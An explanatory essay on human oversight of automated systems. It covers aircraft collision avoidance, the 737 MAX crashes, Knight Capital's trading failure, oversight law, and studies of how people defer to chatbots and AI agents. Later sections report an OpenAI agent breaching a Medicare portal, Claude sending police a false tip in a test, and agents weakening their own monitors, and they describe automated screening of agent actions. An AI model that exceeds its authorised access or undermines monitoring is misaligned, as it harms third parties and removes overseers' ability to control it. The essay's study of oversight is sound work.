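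The sensors cannot measure the other aircraft's position exactly. ACAS X therefore looks up the table's values for several possible situations, weights them by how likely each situation is, and picks the advisory with the best weighted average.

Some of the resulting advice looks strange. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the best choice is to give no advice although a collision is seconds away, because neither climbing nor descending could prevent it. If the aircraft are further apart and at nearly the same height, it can be better to wait until it is clear which one will end up higher.

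No pilot could work out such a table, let alone in five seconds. But the engineers chose the penalties and the model of how aircraft move, and they can look up any entry. They can also test the system on huge numbers of encounters simulated from statistical models. The models built before ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. This testing gives pilots good reason to defer to the table, although they will never understand its individual entries.

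### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, they made the nose rise more easily than certification rules allowed. Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down without pilot approval by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the software did not limit the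 number of activations.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died. The aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, and that crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. But they left important details out of the maintenance log, including how they had regained control.

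None of these pilots knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight crew's manual with the regulator's agreement. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. After the accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews to cut power to the motor if the stabiliser moved by itself.

On 10 March 2019, after a sensor failure, the MCAS software pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew disconnected the software by cutting power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Knowing how to disconnect the software was not enough once it had put the aircraft in a position that was hard to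 recover from.

Boeing had counted on pilots as the safeguard. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's tests of false activations had not simulated a failed sensor, which sets off several other alarms at once. The real crews had to find the cause while those alarms were going off.

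The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also practise the failure in a simulator. The limits on how often and how far MCAS can act matter most, because they protect even a crew that has not yet understood what is wrong.

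### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, ran out of control on 1 August 2012. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. SMARS split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges.

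Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares its child orders bought or sold so that it could stop once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect that a parent order was complete, but the fault went unnoticed because the function was not in use.

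In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. It reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived with the setting switched on, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

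To fill 212 parent orders, the router sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of employees, each mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

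Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, in an account meant to hold no more than $2 million. But that limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's monitoring tool showed positions but not limits, gave no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have been reached almost at once.

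Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the losses even before anyone understood the cause.

Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm corrected that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight checked that existing controls worked but never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

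### Why the harm got out of control

TCAS, MCAS and Knight's router were all too fast or too complex for users to check their reasoning at the time. They differed in what their makers had done beforehand:

| | TCAS | MCAS before the accidents | Knight's router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Simulated encounters and flight tests | Simulator tests without the alarms that a failed sensor causes | No retest of Power Peg after the change in 2005 |
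| Redundancy | Air traffic control normally keeps aircraft apart first | One sensor per flight | No second person checked the installation |
| Time to respond | About 35 seconds, for a manoeuvre pilots have trained for | Seconds, for a fault pilots first had to identify | Losses from the first minute |
| Limits | Pilots carry out the manoeuvre | A limit on each push, but not on their number | No limit that stopped orders automatically |

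TCAS lacks some protections, since an aircraft carries only one unit and may fly for up to ten days with it broken. But a broken TCAS usually gives no alerts, so pilots rely on controllers and their own eyes, whereas MCAS and Knight's router kept acting when they failed.

When an automated system keeps acting, the total damage is roughly the harm it does per minute multiplied by the minutes until someone stops it. Faster detection shortens that time, but people still need to notice the problem, agree that it is real and work out how to stop the system. A limit on the system's cumulative actions limits the damage however long that takes. MCAS and Power Peg both lacked such a limit, so actions that were individually small could keep adding up. AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves need one too.

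### Requiring a human overseer

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automation by requiring that a person stay involved. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

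EU data protection law restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who approves everything. To prevent this, EU regulators say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token review doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it in their decisions.

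Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can understand, override and stop them, and who can remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

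Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. The law also doesn't require overseers to catch any particular share of the system's errors, so a company could train its staff, give them a stop button and never find out whether they notice mistakes.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world and argued that people generally can't do what the policies require. They follow wrong advice, override right advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and explanations do not reliably help. Green also argued that having an overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a system it should have rejected and blame the employee in charge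 when something goes wrong.

Oversight can fail even when the overseer is attentive. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong. An overseer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 90 decisions. If the overseer also mistakenly reverses 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions, that adds 97 errors. The total rises from 300 errors to 307, although everyone believes that a person has checked the decisions.

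Green argues that government agencies should have to justify algorithms before using them, not that they should let algorithms decide alone. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it were approved.

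Some field evidence is more favourable to overseers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had the details of the call, the family's records, and enough time to consider both. The study shows that overseers can notice errors when they have information of their own, but not that they would do so in a job where they see only the algorithm's output.

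Another reply is that Green's objection applies to badly designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. The Lion Air crew had the power to disconnect MCAS but did not know it existed. Knight's staff could see their losses but didn't know what was causing them or when to shut the system down. These conditions help predict where oversight will fail, but they also support Green's demand for evidence, since an organisation has to find out whether its overseers meet them.

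Human review also serves purposes besides catching errors. Someone refused a loan may want to explain a fact missing from the lender's data, and needs a person who will listen and can change the decision. The reviewer then has information the algorithm lacked, which makes a justified override more likely. This is a good argument for the right to contest a decision under Article 22, but a weaker one for having an employee approve thousands of decisions that nobody has questioned.

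Organisations can test their overseers by occasionally inserting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Airports already do this with security staff by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Before Utah lets the AI in its prescription pilot work with less supervision, the same test could show whether the physicians are catching its mistakes. The test would not help with a system like Knight's router, which made 1,500 trades a second. A system that fast has to be stopped by an automatic limit, which people can set in advance.

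## Chatbots and AI agents

The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS does one job, so its record in past encounters is good evidence of how it will handle the next encounter. A chatbot answers questions about tax law, medicines and old films in the same fluent style, and a user who has found it reliable on tax law and medicines has learned little about how reliable it is on old films. AI agents use the same kind of model to carry out tasks, so their users may have to judge hundreds of small actions instead of one answer.

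Suppose 90% of a user's questions are ordinary ones that a chatbot answers correctly 99% of the time, and the other 10% are obscure ones that it answers correctly 50% of the time. The chatbot is then right on about 94% of all questions. A user who checks a hundred answers will find about six mistakes and may conclude that any new answer has a 94% chance of being right, but the chance is only 50% if the question is obscure.

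Keeping a separate record for each kind of question would help, but users often can't tell which questions are hard for a chatbot. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Someone who had just watched the films would probably find all six easy. Three leading models often answered five of them correctly, but all three failed the sixth, which asked what vehicle a character drives.

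### Following right and wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested how well people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

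In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat window with GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

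The second figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot got about 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who opened the chat were equally good at puzzles, and their mistakes were mostly the tempting ones, then about 54 of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer would have been wrong without the chatbot, and it misled the other 26 or so.

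Accuracy over all the puzzles, including those on which nobody opened the chat, gives a clearer picture of the effect:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot that would give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot that would give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it averaged about 51%, slightly more than those without it. If its effect depends only on how often it is right, access helps whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time. Most chatbots would do far better than that on puzzles like these.

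Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person. But participants with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not clearly fall as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. This is more worrying, because people who can't tell that a chatbot is doing badly won't know when to stop relying on it.

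People became more selective when they had a reason to be careful and could learn from their mistakes. In a third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback, and followed right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). In the used-car experiment, by contrast, the fullest display made people follow more advice, both right and wrong.

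Everyone in the incentive group received both pay and feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more. Some of the gain probably came from people working harder on the puzzles, since accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot also rose, from 42% to 64%. Most people who ask a chatbot about a contract or a rash get no such feedback and can't check the answer with a minute of arithmetic.

### Giving up "I don't know"

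A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people, using their six film questions. Some participants could ask an AI, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, and everyone could say "I don't know".

The researchers chose the questions because this AI got them wrong almost every time. The experiments therefore show what people do when an AI is unreliable, but not how often AI misleads people in everyday life.

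In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they did. A repeat with stored AI answers gave 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Where it was, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing:

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
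|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries now do in many search engines. This made little difference to how rarely people said "I don't know".

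Money made people more cautious. They asked for the AI's answer less often and were right more often, but still answered far too many questions. The figures for the third experiment imply that people without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions, while people with AI lost about 36.

Participants also gave fewer correct answers with the AI than without it, so access to it displaced knowledge they already had, but their confidence rose. In the second experiment, where no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among people with it, although those with AI were right only 10% of the time.

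Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI's poor record on these questions rules out sensible delegation as an explanation. That record shows that delegating failed, but it could still have been reasonable, because participants didn't know the questions had been picked to defeat the AI, and nobody told them their scores. With these payments, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A person who vaguely remembers a red uniform, and who has found chatbots right about most facts, could reasonably expect the AI's answer to be more likely right than wrong. Their mistake would be to assume that a good record on other facts carries over to details that few people have written about.

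IBM Think quotes Capraro as saying that participants seemed to outsource the judgement altogether, whereas people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. The comparison is loose because people can move partway towards advice when estimating a number, such as a man's weight, but not when choosing between distinct answers, such as a sidecar and a scooter. The experiments also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person, so they can't show that people defer more to an AI than to a confident friend.

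Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked in real conversations for signs that the AI could distort what users believe, value or do. According to The Decoder, it found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300 and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. These rates measure the potential for harm, not how often users formed false beliefs or regretted their actions. They also exclude the much more ordinary case in which someone accepts a wrong fact.

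### When both options are defensible

Many questions people bring to an AI have no single right answer. Anthropic's Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published an experiment on such questions on 27 October 2026. They recruited 61 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data and asked them to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its members. Fifty of the analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

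The task included four choices between two reasonable methods. For example, analysts could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, as The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains. For each choice, a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to argue for that method without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it.

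The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. An average method was therefore chosen 86% of the time when the coin flip favoured it and 14% when it did not, a difference of 72 percentage points. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* adds that many analysts gave up an opinion they had already stated. They changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, but in only 6% when it agreed.

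When participants later explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said that an argument had come from the agent.

Neither method was wrong, so it is hard to say whether these analysts relied on the agent too much. They may not have deferred at all, since an analyst who thinks an argument through and finds it convincing has not deferred. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a sound argument need not mean giving up one's own judgement.

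If a coin flip decides which method an agent favours, two equally skilled analysts can hear good arguments for opposite methods. Each is persuaded and makes a choice they can defend, but neither has weighed the two arguments against each other. Each would probably have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way, so the argument they heard explains their choice less well than they think. A simple precaution is to ask the agent for the best case for the other option before deciding.

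The harm from this kind of influence may also appear only when many people use the same system. A hundred analysts who would otherwise split evenly between two methods, showing readers that experts disagree, may instead split 86 to 14 if they all use an agent with the same bias. Readers will then see a consensus that the agent created. The coin flips prevented this in the experiment, but a commercial model's bias will usually be the same for all its users.

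The agent had less effect on the final advice. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all farms when the agent favoured this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The advice depended more on the numerical results and how they compared with the programme's threshold. TecnoAndroid notes that the agent's effect on the recommendation was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Just over half of the analysts who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. They may well have been right, even though the agent had shaped the steps that led to the recommendation.

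The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences and used only one task, so 86% is not an estimate of how much an ordinary agent sways its users. The agent may also have helped the analysts. The 50 who worked with it took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of them made serious methodological errors. The 11 who worked without it took a median of 90 minutes, and 6 made such errors. But those 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average, which could explain both differences.

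Checking that an analysis is sound does not reveal this kind of steering. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI agents analysed the same data to test the same hypothesis without human help. Their conclusions varied about as much as those of human research teams, and the researchers could shift them by changing the model or the persona assigned to it. This was true even among analyses that passed a check for sound methods. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents make it easy to try many defensible analyses and report only the one that gives the preferred answer.

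Agents also make a remedy possible, because they can run every version of an analysis with little effort. If an analysis involves four choices, each between two methods, it has 16 versions, which an agent could run in an afternoon. An analyst who reports all 16 results no longer has to justify choosing one, and readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choices.

### From asking to letting it act

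People seem to hold an AI to a higher standard when it will act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. The researchers built the advisers from a questionnaire about each participant's values, so that an adviser could share those values, recommend the option the values seemed to favour, or do both.

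Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). They may have wanted a challenge they could take seriously. For new tasks, they moved towards the adviser that shared both their values and their choice of option. They also refused all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of choices when they would only consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, and people may become less cautious once an agent is saving them time.

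Developers' own records suggest that people usually defer to AI agents. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command or changing a file. As with advice, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests.

Users can also let Claude Code act without asking for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic figures showing that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

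Experienced users may have moved from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That would be a sensible use of attention if most actions are harmless and easy to undo. But users often interrupt only after the agent has acted, which is too late if it has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file. The figures may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent. People who distrust it may quit long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remain even if nobody changed their habits.

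Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product. For agents that other companies build on its models, it could see only individual actions and couldn't connect them over time. Its evidence on the effects of experience therefore comes mainly from programmers, who can often test an agent's work by running it. People who use agents to book travel or answer customers may have no equivalent test.

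Approving requests is only a small part of supervising an agent, because many decisions never reach the user. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions and judge who had made each one. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This is a normal way to delegate, but it fails when a decision about method has consequences the user would care about, such as which customers' records to open to fix a bug.

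Reading everything an agent does soon becomes impractical. By August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic employees ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. An employee who did nothing but check this work would have ten minutes for each hour of it. Anthropic estimated that reading all the output from these sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams.

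Anthropic screens its internal agents' actions automatically. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any time in August. The screening system checked every action before it was carried out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. At ten seconds per decision, the same work would have required about 17,000 full-time employees.

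Automatic screening can stop an agent's action in time, whereas a person reading the log the next day would be too late. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. To find that out, operators have to plant actions that the system should block, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. Agents have sometimes weakened the systems meant to monitor them, so the screening needs to run where the agent can't change it.

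Even people who see the results may not notice that an agent has served them badly. In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic let agents buy and sell goods for 69 of its employees over Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The agents haggled and closed deals without asking anyone. In two of the market's four runs, some employees had a weaker model as their agent. Those employees got worse deals but did not notice, because they saw only the prices their own agents obtained and could not know what a better agent would have achieved.

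### Other people's systems

A user's approval does not protect people who never agreed to deal with the agent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

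The delay matters even if little harm followed. The portal's operators were best placed to find out what the agent had reached, close the gap and warn anyone affected, but for about three months they could not act on what OpenAI knew. A breach can also look minor in September partly because nobody happened to exploit the same weakness in July.

In September, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and released six, according to The Business Times. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents. According to The Insider, Claude sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an internal test, and agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

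Public reports help outsiders judge what agents may do, but they are a poor way to notify a particular victim. Like news reports of navigation accidents, they also can't show how often harm occurs. The Medicare case suggests a more specific duty for developers: to tell the owner of an affected system as soon as they know. Legal duties of human oversight would not achieve this by themselves, because an overseer can attend to the user's interests and still overlook a stranger's.

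### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave and address how far people should rely on those models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says people can reasonably trust a source they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. It asks Claude to help bring about a world in which trust in AI meets both conditions.

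A person who believes everything a very accurate chatbot tells them meets the first condition but not the second, because they would go on believing it if it became less accurate. Shaw and Nave's participants were in roughly this position, since their confidence hardly changed with the number of wrong answers they received. A model can help its users meet the second condition only by giving them signals, such as a source to check or an honest statement of doubt, which they may ignore.

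The constitution also distinguishes kinds of dependence by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Claude should simply provide code to someone who wants it to work and has no wish to learn how to write it, but should help differently if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. This test is sensible for a single request but harder to apply to habits that build up slowly. A doctor who approved of each use of an AI to search colonoscopy images might still regret forgetting how to search them unaided.

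OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a model's possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also says that a model should mention its uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences.

A ranking doesn't settle when a model should stay silent, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. If a right answer is worth 1, silence is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs k, a model that is right with probability p should answer when

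p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k).

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is 50%. If the harm is four times the good, as it might be with a drug dose, the threshold rises to 80%. A chatbot often doesn't know what the user will do with the answer, so it can't work out k, the ratio of harm to good. In that case, stating the uncertainty and leaving the decision to the user may be better than silence or a confident reply, provided users take the uncertainty into account.

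Under the constitution, Claude should avoid needless pauses on long tasks when it works as an agent, but take special care with destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually when asking a person is most worth the delay. This would save users' attention for important requests, which seems better than asking them for a hundred routine approvals. However, the agent has to recognise which actions are destructive, and if it misjudges an action's effects, it may not ask when it should.

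### Whether doubt and silence help users

Some evidence suggests that users respond to stated doubt. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately overall. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Stated doubt reduced overreliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

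Expressions of doubt help in practice only if a model makes them mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If a model hedges every answer, people can't tell which answers are good and which are bad, and they may learn to ignore the hedges. The film experiments tested no safeguards, as IBM Think notes, so they can't show whether a warning would have helped.

A more drastic signal is to give no advice at all. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested how people respond to this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026). Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that advised on every decision, while the other group's AI advised on only some and told users that it was selective. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

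The effect of the AI sometimes staying silent depended on how participants rated their own financial expertise. Self-rated experts accepted more of the advice they did receive, while other participants tended to accept less. When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts accepted less and less of it as the experiment went on, although its quality never fell. Occasional silence slowed this decline.

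Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. A confident person has to compare each recommendation with their own view and decide which to trust, so fewer recommendations mean less of this work. A less confident person doesn't benefit in the same way, because they wanted help with the decisions they now have to make alone. This fits the earlier finding that professionals give little weight to advice of any kind, and it suggests that giving them fewer recommendations is a way to reach them without making the advice more accurate.

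The AI in this experiment withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound, so accepting more of it could only help. The self-rated experts did seem to become more accurate, although this result was exploratory. The experiment did not test the main reason for an AI to withhold advice, which is to avoid giving bad advice. If the AI were sometimes wrong, withholding advice in the same way could also make these experts accept more bad advice, because they would assume that it gives advice only when it has good reason to. That assumption was false here, since the advice was no better than what the other group received.

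Developers need to show that a model withholds answers in the right cases before they tell users it is selective. They can check this by recording the answers it withholds and later scoring them against the answers it gives. Even if the model withholds the right ones, less confident users, who often have the most to gain from its good advice, may still respond by ignoring more of it.

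## Machine-checked proofs

Users of chatbots and forecasting programs have to rely mostly on a track record, because they can't follow how the system reached its answer. In mathematics and some kinds of programming, people can instead ask an AI for a proof that a much simpler program can check. The AI's error rate then matters little, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. People still have to trust the checker and confirm that the statement the AI proved is the one they intended.

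*Proof assistants*, the programs that do this checking, are decades older than chatbots. In 1976 Appel and Haken used a long computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Georges Gonthier had turned their theorem into about 60,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Rocq by 2005. AI has made such work much faster. Claude took 11 days to turn the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checkable code, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

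### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a proof assistant called Lean for their mathematical results. The first step is to write the statement in Lean's formal language. Fermat's Last Theorem can look like this:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

If a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number above 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ.

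The AI then writes a proof, which Lean expands until every logical step is explicit. Finally, a small core program called the *kernel* checks each step. A one-line theorem shows what this involves:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Here A and B are any two claims, ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of "A and B". The second line is the proof. The kernel infers that `h.right` proves B and `h.left` proves A. The rule `And.intro` joins two proofs in the order given, so the result is a proof of "B and A", which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it. If the AI had put `h.left` first, the result would have been a proof of "A and B", and the kernel would have rejected it.

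In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that an AI's hallucinations do no harm in this setting, because the checker rejects them and the AI has to try again. Suppose 99 of every 100 proofs an AI writes are wrong. A checker with a sound kernel would accept only the correct one. A human referee who accepted every correct proof and caught 95% of the wrong ones would still accept about five wrong proofs for each correct one, so only about 17% of the accepted proofs would be right.

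Some proofs are too long for any referee to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Mathematicians who accept the result on this basis are still deferring, but to a small program whose rules experts understand.

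### What people still have to judge

A kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone left the condition `0 < a` out of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no proof would pass. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a typing error changed `2 < n` to `n < 0`, no natural number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be true but empty, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

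Definitions can mislead in the same way. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction may misunderstand a theorem that subtracts natural numbers.

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about mismatches between a Lean formalization and the proof written in ordinary language, and cites critics who argue that one formalization had this problem. If they are right, the theorem may still be true, because Lean checked the formal version of the argument. But people who study the written proof could be learning one that doesn't work.

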